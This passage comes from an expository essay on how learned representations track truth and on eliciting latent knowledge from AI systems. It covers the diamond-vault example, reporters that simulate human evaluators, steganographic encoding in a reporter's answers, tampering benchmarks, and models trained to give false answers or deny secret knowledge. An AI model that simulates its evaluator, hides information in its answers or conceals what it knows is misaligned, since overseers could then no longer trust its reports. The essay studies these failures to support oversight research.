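| The fuel level | 1.000 | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Both | 1.235 | 0.993 | 1.235 |

When the target is both records, every bit about the photograph is also a bit about the target. Keeping the extra 0.242 bits therefore improves the objective whenever β exceeds 1, so the ideal bottleneck retains the fuel level even on days when the clerk's entry is wrong.

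If the driver makes random errors on 10% of days, adding a clean copy of the fuel level gains only 0.107 bits, so it is worthwhile only when β exceeds about 2.3. More records like the driver's, each with independent errors, bring the gain back toward 0.242 bits and the threshold back toward 1. Adding more clerks who copy the same needle would change neither the gain nor the threshold.

Minimum description length gives a similar result. Suppose a rule for reading the fuel level takes 1,000 bits and deriving each record from that level takes another 20, while a separate shortcut for each record takes 120 bits. For n records, the shared rule takes 1,000 + 20n bits and the shortcuts take 120n, so the shared rule is shorter once there are more than ten records, even if every shortcut works perfectly in training. But if the needle never sticks in training, it predicts every record as well as the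 fuel level does, and adding more records doesn't help distinguish the two.

### Do efficient codes agree?

Two recent theories are attempts to show that different learners will find the same shared causes. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation concerns codes that let a reader recover any part of the data while reading as little as possible. Suppose three records each contain the same fuel level and one detail of their own, and each item takes 1 bit. A compressor could mix all four bits into one block, but a reader would have to decode the whole block to recover one record. Storing the fuel level and the three details separately also takes four bits, and a reader then needs only two of them for any one record. The two codes are equally good by the standard of ordinary compression, but the second is better by the standard of condensation. Eisenstat proves that codes close to the optimum must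 approximately agree on such shared pieces.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents has a shorter proof. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent if one can work it out from either observation alone, and if the observations are conditionally independent given Λ. Suppose another learner uses a different variable, M, that also makes them conditionally independent. Then

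H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0.

The inequality holds because both observations determine Λ, so any uncertainty about Λ that remained after learning M would be information the observations still shared. M therefore determines Λ, though it may also contain other information. For example, if a photograph of the sight glass and an accurate delivery record share only the fuel level, any variable that accounts for the link between them must contain the fuel level.

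Real instruments rarely meet these conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of the theorem that allow small deviations, but a driver who is wrong on one day in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the tank, which is not small. The theorem also applies to whatever the observations share. If two clerks copy the same needle reading without error, the natural latent of their logs is that reading, and learners who agree on it can all be wrong about the tank.

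### Predicting the whole future

A sequence supplies many targets because everything that comes later can serve as one. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between a sequence's past and its future. This is usually a tiny part of the information in the past. They show that as the observed past gets longer, it can level off, grow logarithmically or grow as a power of the length. If an observer learns a model with K parameters from T observations, predictive information grows as about (K/2) log₂ T.

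Suppose a sequence repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who has seen a long stretch knows which of the three positions comes next, and the past gives no other information about the future. The predictive information is therefore log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, however many random digits have gone by. An ideal bottleneck that predicts the future from the past would discard the old random digits and keep the position, which is the true hidden state of the process.

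This is an example of a causal state, a concept that Shalizi and Crutchfield helped to develop. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal state is again the minimal sufficient statistic, with the whole future as the label. At the depot, a stuck needle keeps the fuel level out of today's log, but later entries may reflect it because the needle may work tomorrow. If fuel levels persist from day to day, a network that predicts many days of entries can predict better by representing today's actual level.

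Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained networks represent hidden states. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in sequences from known processes. An observer of such a process can calculate a belief state, b, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After token x, the new probability of state s′ is

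b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) p(x,s′|s) / p(x),

where p(x) is the probability the observer gave to that token.

Belief states can differ even when they imply the same next-token prediction. In the repeating sequence, an observer who has seen only "01" and one who has seen only "10" both give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. But the second digit to come is certain to be 0 after "01" and has only a 25% chance of being 0 after "10". A network that has to make only one prediction, of the next digit, could merge the two states.

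For a process with three hidden states, plotting all the possible belief states (the probabilities of each hidden state given the inputs so far) gives a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal numbers to these probabilities and recovered the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. When they refitted the map with the belief states assigned to the wrong inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the center, so the map had not simply imposed the shape.

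A second process produced two random bits and then a third that showed whether they differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token. These distinctions were spread across layers, and recovering all of them required combining the layers.

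These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions. They report that later work found the same geometry in recurrent networks. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention, which combines information from different tokens, approximates the belief update in small transformers.

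Even a perfect result of this kind would apply only to hidden states that affect the tokens. Many mechanisms can produce the same sequence, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the smallest one. Natural language would have more hidden states than a network has internal numbers, so the network would have to compress its beliefs further, and nobody knows what it would leave out.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

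If shared causes are the best code, networks trained on different data should come to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that this is happening. They argue that networks with different training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons:

- Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few.
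- Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a proof for an idealized world in which networks learn to judge whether two observations tend to occur close together. The best similarity score for observations a and b is their pointwise mutual information, log[p(a,b) / p(a)p(b)], plus a constant. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, the probabilities are the same for images and text, so a network trained on images and one trained on text learn the same similarities. The proof fails if an observation loses information. For example, a fuel gauge that reads "full" for both full and empty tanks breaks the one-to-one match.

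Huh and colleagues measured convergence in real networks using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. Among 78 vision models compared separately, those that performed well on more tasks also had more similar representations. But the overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a strong result.

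Several studies in 2026 disputed the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) pointed out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. They estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions. After they corrected for it, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another, not on the whole arrangement.

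Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test was also too easy. It used only 1,024 pictures, so the nearest neighbor of a car might be any other vehicle. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between models of the same kind stayed between about 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap was stable if the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that language and vision models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Recent language models also did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

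The dispute is partly about what to measure. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each representation with the shortest possible network. They found growing agreement about which items were linked, but much less about distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the local measure. They also showed that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend, and consider global convergence an open question.

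Even complete convergence would not show that the shared representation is true. Two networks trained on logs from the same faulty gauge would agree on its readings even when those readings were wrong. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the inference that they reflect an underlying reality, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. Koepke and colleagues note that models trained on overlapping internet data should agree on broad categories anyway. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately rather than remove them. They also limit their argument to models trained on many tasks, since a model may be able to solve a narrow task with shortcuts.

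### Agents with many goals

Another line of argument concerns what a system must know to act well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose decision, such as a prediction, does not affect the environment. The agent adapts to changes in the environment, such as a variable being forced to a fixed value. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent makes the best decision after every change in a large class, then, except in finely tuned cases, one can reconstruct from its decisions the causes and probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is slightly less accurate.

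This condition is stricter than an ordinary bottleneck. Suppose an agent is rewarded for predicting the clerk's entry. If someone covers the camera and empties the tank, the best prediction depends on how the fuel moves the needle. An agent that can handle every such change needs a model of the fuel as well as the needle, even though its reward depends on the entry. Ordinary training on a log tests the agent on almost none of these changes.

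Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent can see the full state of a finite environment whose rules stay fixed, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Suppose a valve fills the tank with an unknown probability p. One can offer the agent a choice between two goals: the valve works at most k times in n attempts, or it works more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. Repeating the offer for different values of k shows where its choice switches, which reveals p. The error of this estimate is at most

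√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the greatest number of steps in a goal and δ is the largest shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. With p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals doesn't need to contain such a model. They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

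Later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose actions at random or see only part of the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. Different hidden processes can lead to the same observations, so Nayebi's theorems cover only distinctions that change the agent's predictions. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish two states if the difference never affects its success at its goals. Richens and colleagues add that their result shows that a model is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

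Research on perception has reached a similar conclusion, that having several goals favors accurate senses. Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) had argued in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* that evolution favors senses that show what is useful rather than what is there. If an animal needs a moderate amount of water and can have only two perceptions, seeing "good" and "bad" serves it better than seeing "high" and "low", although "bad" then covers both too much and too little. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) replied in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. In their simulations, accurate perception evolved when animals had several goals but could not change their senses to suit each one. For example, an animal that sometimes drinks from a river and sometimes wades across it needs to know how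 high the water is.

### Truth directions in language models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a representation of truth in language models. They gave the models simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and recorded their internal activity. In large enough models, a single direction in this activity separated true statements from false ones, and a probe trained on one subject often worked on others. Moving the activity along this direction could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse, so the model used the information. Probes trained to detect probable text were worse at separating true statements from false ones, so the direction wasn't simply a measure of how probable the text was.

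*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) offers one explanation of why a model that only predicts text would represent truth. It uses a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence states two facts, with answers that are either both correct or both random. If the first answer is false, the second must be random, so a model that can tell whether the first is true can better predict the second. This saves nearly 1 bit on the second answer if half of the sequences are true and each fact has many possible answers. In the experiment, the network first memorized the facts and only later separated true sequences from false ones.

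Truth is useful here because it helps to predict several things, as the fuel level does when there are two records at the depot. But this explanation requires false statements to occur together, and it works best when they are unpredictable. If a group of writers share the same misconceptions, a model can predict their text by recognizing the group and learning what its members believe. This fits with Krestnikov's finding that models mostly fail to filter out consistent false rules.

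Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Doing so would require statements that people commonly get wrong.

### Rare facts and popular beliefs

More targets help preserve a fact only if enough of them depend on it. Suppose each photograph at the depot comes with one record to predict, and it is the driver's record only 1% of the time. Keeping the fuel level as well as the needle still takes 0.242 more bits, but it now improves prediction by only 0.0024 bits on average, so it is worthwhile only if β exceeds 100. A bottleneck will therefore drop many facts that matter to someone but seldom affect the training data. If no record depends on a fact once the rest of the representation is known, the ideal bottleneck drops that fact at every β.

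Even when many targets depend on the truth, others may depend on what people believe. A language model may then represent both the truth and the beliefs, just as the best representation for the depot's two records contains both the fuel level and the needle reading. Such a representation is truthful in the sense used here, but the model could still give either one as its answer.

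## Getting a model to report what it knows

When a network represents both the fuel level and the needle's reading, researchers still need a way to extract the fuel level. They can train a probe to do this if they know the fuel level on enough days, including days when the needle was stuck. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers the harder case in which nobody can supply this training data, because people can't tell when the instruments are wrong.

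### A vault, a predictor and two reporters

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses, using sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, a network called the predictor, takes the start of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera looks as good as a plan that protects it. But a predictor that forecasts the video correctly probably computes that the picture will be there, so its internal state should contain information about the theft.

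The proposed remedy is a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The world state, W, is whether the diamond is there. The label, Y, is the answer a person gives after watching the video. Developers train the reporter on cases that people can judge and hope it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't.

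Two different reporters fit such training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and converts it into an answer. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and reports what a person would conclude from them. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, but when a thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

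Consistent errors in the training answers favor the simulator, because it reproduces them. If the translator is 1,000 bits shorter and one answer in 1,000 contains a consistent error, then by the crossover formula for description length, the simulator gives the shorter total description after about 88,000 answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce such errors, including an AI critic that points out possible mistakes and a rule that counts an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another is better. For most of their analysis, they assume there are no errors. The two reporters then fit the training answers equally well, and a penalty or some other bias in training determines which one training produces.

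Better training data may not break the tie. Someone could secretly plan a way to fool the camera and then label the result, so that a reporter simulating an ordinary observer would get it wrong. But a reporter simulating a more careful observer would still get it right. If AI assistants taught people more about the world, the reporter could simulate those better-informed people. The remaining difference concerns events that even they would not understand, which nobody can label.

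### Penalties on the reporter

A penalty on description length seems to favor the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about vaults, thieves and cameras, while a translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state.

The human model has a fixed size, but the translation rules can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this problem with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. They imagine people in that world who see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or collide. The predictor tracks every cell, so a translator has to store the cell pattern of each object.

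Suppose these people recognize 1,000 kinds of object, and their way of reasoning takes 1 million bits to describe. If each object is a pattern of 100 cells, at one bit per cell, the translator takes 100,000 bits and a length penalty selects it. At 10,000 cells per object, the translator takes 10 million bits, so the penalty selects the simulator.

The simulator can be even shorter if the predictor already contains a model of people, as a language model does. A reporter that shares weights with the predictor can reuse that model of people instead of storing its own. Christiano and colleagues think such sharing is almost inevitable if developers train the two together.

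One variant of the penalty also counts the length of the predictor:

L(reporter) + L(predictor given reporter).

A direct translator works only with a predictor that represents the world in a particular way, so knowing the translator shortens the description of the predictor. A human simulator works with any predictor that produces videos, so knowing the simulator shortens that description much less. However, the saving can't exceed the length of the predictor's description. If the translator is 9 million bits longer than the simulator, the penalty can favor it only if the predictor takes more than 9 million bits to describe. A predictor based on the Game of Life might track an enormous number of cells and still have a short description, because every cell follows the same three rules.

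The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a 2022 contest for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), describes another variant. Developers would train a series of increasingly complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize only the change from one reporter to the next. The hope is that the reporter starts as a translator and needs only small updates to remain one. But a predictor might start predicting in an entirely new way, such as by tracking moving objects instead of cells. The reporter would then need a whole new set of translation rules at once, and adding a human simulator for that part could take a shorter description than adding those rules.

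A penalty on computation time might favor the translator, because a simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while a translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. This fails if the reasoning in the training questions is easy for the simulator. The simulator's computation time then stays fixed, while the translator may have to consult more and more of the predictor as it grows. Very hard questions do not necessarily help, since both reporters could fail on an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues still consider this penalty more promising, because they can't rule out that translation is reliably faster on some set of questions.

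*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also discusses a penalty on using results that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. A translator needs only the earlier result that the thief takes the diamond, which is available before the predictor has computed whether the camera will show any sign of the theft.

The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief takes it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either what is true or what people will believe finishes sooner than the translator, but it gives the wrong answer if the theft goes ahead. Penalizing the number of variables the reporter reads has a similar weakness, because determining what people will believe may take fewer variables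 than determining what is true.

A last group of penalties targets inconsistencies between answers about different situations. Suppose an innocent-looking action has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of stopping the thief, but people don't know it can lead to tampering. When the diamond looks safe, which happens about half the time, they consider the two explanations equally likely. A simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defense in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%, when independent events would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports 49%, 1% and 0.5%, which is consistent with independence. Developers could penalize the simulator's odd correlation, but a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to remove it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would often take less computation than translating, though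 they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Among the contest's prizewinning approaches, the one from Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and another entrant comes closest to an information bottleneck. It adds a compressor that turns the predictor's state into a shorter representation, Z, from which the reporter must still be able to answer a large set of questions, S. Training either makes Z as small as possible or penalizes Z when another network can reconstruct the video from it. The hope is that Z will contain enough for the reporter to answer honestly but too little for it to work out in detail what a person would believe.

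The counterexample is a compressor that does the simulation itself. It calculates the probability that a person who has watched the video would assign to each possible set of answers to S, then stores the result in the most efficient code. If S contains ten yes-or-no questions, this code needs at most ten bits on average, while the predictor's state might take millions.

An ideal bottleneck with the person's answers as its label would discard any information that doesn't help predict those answers. The person would give the same answers about a vault with a diamond and a vault with a perfect picture of a diamond, so the two vaults would share a codeword. The predictor's state distinguishes them, but the penalty meant to reveal the predictor's knowledge would remove that distinction from the code Z, and by the data-processing inequality no reporter that reads only Z could recover it.

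A compressor could also work out the true answers to S and store only those. When people's answers are always right in training, this takes exactly as many bits as storing people's answers, so code length alone does not favor either compressor. It does penalize leaving the predictor's own description of the world in Z for the reporter to translate, because that description includes many details irrelevant to S.

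The judges at the Alignment Research Center doubt that the simulating compressor is computationally feasible, because the most direct method has to go through every possible world to calculate the probabilities. Approximations that need little computation may exist in some settings, but relying on them adds another pessimistic assumption, and direct translation might be the best practical shortcut. The judges expect that the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. They also acknowledge that compression seems to make a bad reporter's task harder.

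### Using answers as the bottleneck

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a different design, in which the reporter's answers are the bottleneck. A separate component has to predict the rest of the video, but it can learn about the situation only by asking the reporter questions. If the reporter simulates a person, its answers omit whatever that person fails to understand, and the predictions get worse when the video depends on what they omit. The driver's delivery record at the depot made the fuel level worth keeping in the same way.

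The design can fail if the predicting component only asks what the camera has recorded so far and does the remaining computation itself. It can also fail through steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. If there are eight equally natural ways to phrase an answer, the choice of phrasing can carry three bits unrelated to the answer's meaning. The three researchers suggest penalizing long or highly variable answers, as well as questions and answers that do not resemble human ones.

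A reporter restricted to "yes" and "no" can still use those words as a code for other information. Suppose the true answer to a question is "yes" 90% of the time, and people don't know the answer. Honest answers carry 0.47 bits each on average, while an arbitrary code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often can carry a full bit. If prediction is the only goal, the code may be more useful than the truth.

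Developers can also require the answers to form a consistent story, which makes it much harder to compute answers that secretly encode information. The reporter could still hide information in its answers about facts that nothing else constrains, such as events on the far side of the moon. Developers can easily exclude questions about irrelevant places, but when tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts undetermined, including whether tampering has occurred.

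### Two impossibility theorems

The counterexamples so far are informal, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two related theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They used causal influence diagrams, which show how facts, decisions and rewards depend on one another. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable given its observations. The agent earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. It is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every set of conditions under consideration.

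One theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes, which are cases where the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Matching the verdict then earns more reward than answering honestly, so every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the depot's evaluator always trusts a needle that is visibly stuck on "full", a capable agent will answer "full" for an empty tank.

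Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If the evaluator reads the sight glass but makes a mistake one day in ten, an honest answer still earns the reward 90% of the time. For a yes-or-no question whose true answer the agent can determine, a mistake is learnable in this sense only if the evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right in that situation. Occasional dipstick readings would therefore help here only if the evaluator used the dipstick on at least half of the days when the needle was stuck.

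The other theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes under some other conditions. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then lead to the same best behavior throughout training. Suppose the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Then it may produce an evaluator simulator. The theorem does not give the probability of that outcome.

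Both theorems also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes the mismatch that made translation long in the Game of Life. The theorems therefore identify a problem that remains even when translation is easy.

### What a penalty changes

A penalty on the reporter's length or internal computation depends on more than its behavior, so it can break the tie between two reporters that behave identically in training. Suppose training minimizes

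share of wrong answers + λ × (length in bits).

If both reporters answer every training question correctly, any positive λ selects the shorter one. In the Game of Life example, this is the translator when objects have 100 cells and the simulator when they have 10,000, so the penalty selects the desired reporter, the translator, only in the first case. Developers who don't know which reporter is shorter can't rule out the simulator, so their strategy is still indifferent by Friedl and colleagues' definition.

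A penalty that favors the translator can still select it when the evaluator makes some consistent errors. Suppose the translator takes 100,000 bits, the simulator takes 1 million, and the evaluator makes a consistent error on 0.1% of questions. Training selects the translator if λ is between about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ per bit. Below that range, the simulator has the lowest total. Above it, a reporter that always answers "yes" does, because it takes almost no bits and is wrong only half the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem on learnable mistakes, because the translator gets less reward than the simulator and so is not robustly capable as Friedl and colleagues define it. If the translator takes 10 million bits, the simulator has a lower total than the translator for every λ.

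Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different penalties and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Developers don't need to know which penalty favors honest reporting, as long as one of them does. The method stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

### Experiments on truthful readout

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a test for language models. Each example is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. A program can make all three falsely indicate a diamond, for example by replacing the diamond with an equally hard rock and changing the functions that report shine and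 name.

The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements correctly indicate a diamond, and in another 10% they indicate one that is gone. The task is to tell these two groups apart without any true labels for the untrusted programs. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen real diamond higher than a randomly chosen fake, so guessing gives 0.5.

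A model trained on the true labels can easily tell the groups apart, so any difficulty comes from not having those labels. Across four datasets, the techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines in most cases but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers built the tampering into the examples by hand, so the results don't show how well the techniques would detect tampering that a model devised itself.

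In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether a probe can find the truth inside a model that gives false answers. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one addition task, the model had to accept a sum in a "Bob" prompt only if the sum's first digit was one too high. Using 8 base models and 12 datasets, they produced 96 "quirky" models.

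Probes trained with correct labels on the models' last layer identified the correct answers almost as well in Bob's contexts (AUROC 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867). In a harder test, probes trained only on Alice's easiest questions were applied to Bob's hardest ones. The table shows how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered. A contrast pair is a question presented twice, once with each of its two possible answers.

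| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions, largely without labels | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions, largely without labels | 15% |

The gap ran from an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.87, and the best probe scored just under 0.8. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the probe recovered 89% of the gap.

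Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the model's activity that assigns probabilities adding up to one to a statement and its negation. It scored low when trained on all questions, which is evidence against relying on consistency alone. One likely reason is that a false rule, such as Bob's, can also give consistent answers.

The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth regardless of the model's output, while results from later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. This resembles the proposed penalty on results computed late, which Christiano and colleagues compared to preferring answers read from earlier layers. That preference can fail, as in the example of the thief who fixes the camera first, but these question sets include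 no such case.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the probes' outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs on new examples differed from these. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detector may partly have responded to the unfamiliar name, since they had fitted it only to Alice's examples.

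These results show that a model can retain knowledge that its answers contradict, but the conditions favored this. The models needed the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the additional training changed their weights only slightly. Training on Bob's answers alone with a strong bottleneck could have removed the information about the correct answers. The logistic regression probes used a fixed L2 penalty, so the experiment does not show whether a different penalty would have helped.

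In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested other ways of getting at hidden knowledge. They trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then measured whether various techniques helped another language model guess the secret. Prefill attacks, which supply the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, were the most effective. They don't require access to the model's internal activity, so reading a representation is not always the best way to find out what it contains.

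*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows, whereas some earlier methods train a separate decoder to interpret its internal activity. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry knowledge, intervenes on them to rule out accidental correlations, and then adjusts the model's activity to elicit the knowledge. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Judging such a readout also requires knowing how often it reports knowledge that the model lacks.

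*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changes the training instead. It trains the model on example judgements, each marked with the level of oversight it was made under, then asks the model for an ideal evaluator's judgement once it is in use. At the depot, the levels might be a clerk who glances at the needle, one who taps the gauge first, and one who also checks yesterday's log. The Alignment Research Center had already described a counterexample to this kind of extrapolation. The model could learn how the training judgements depend on the marked level, and that relationship may not lead to the truth at a level no real evaluator reached.
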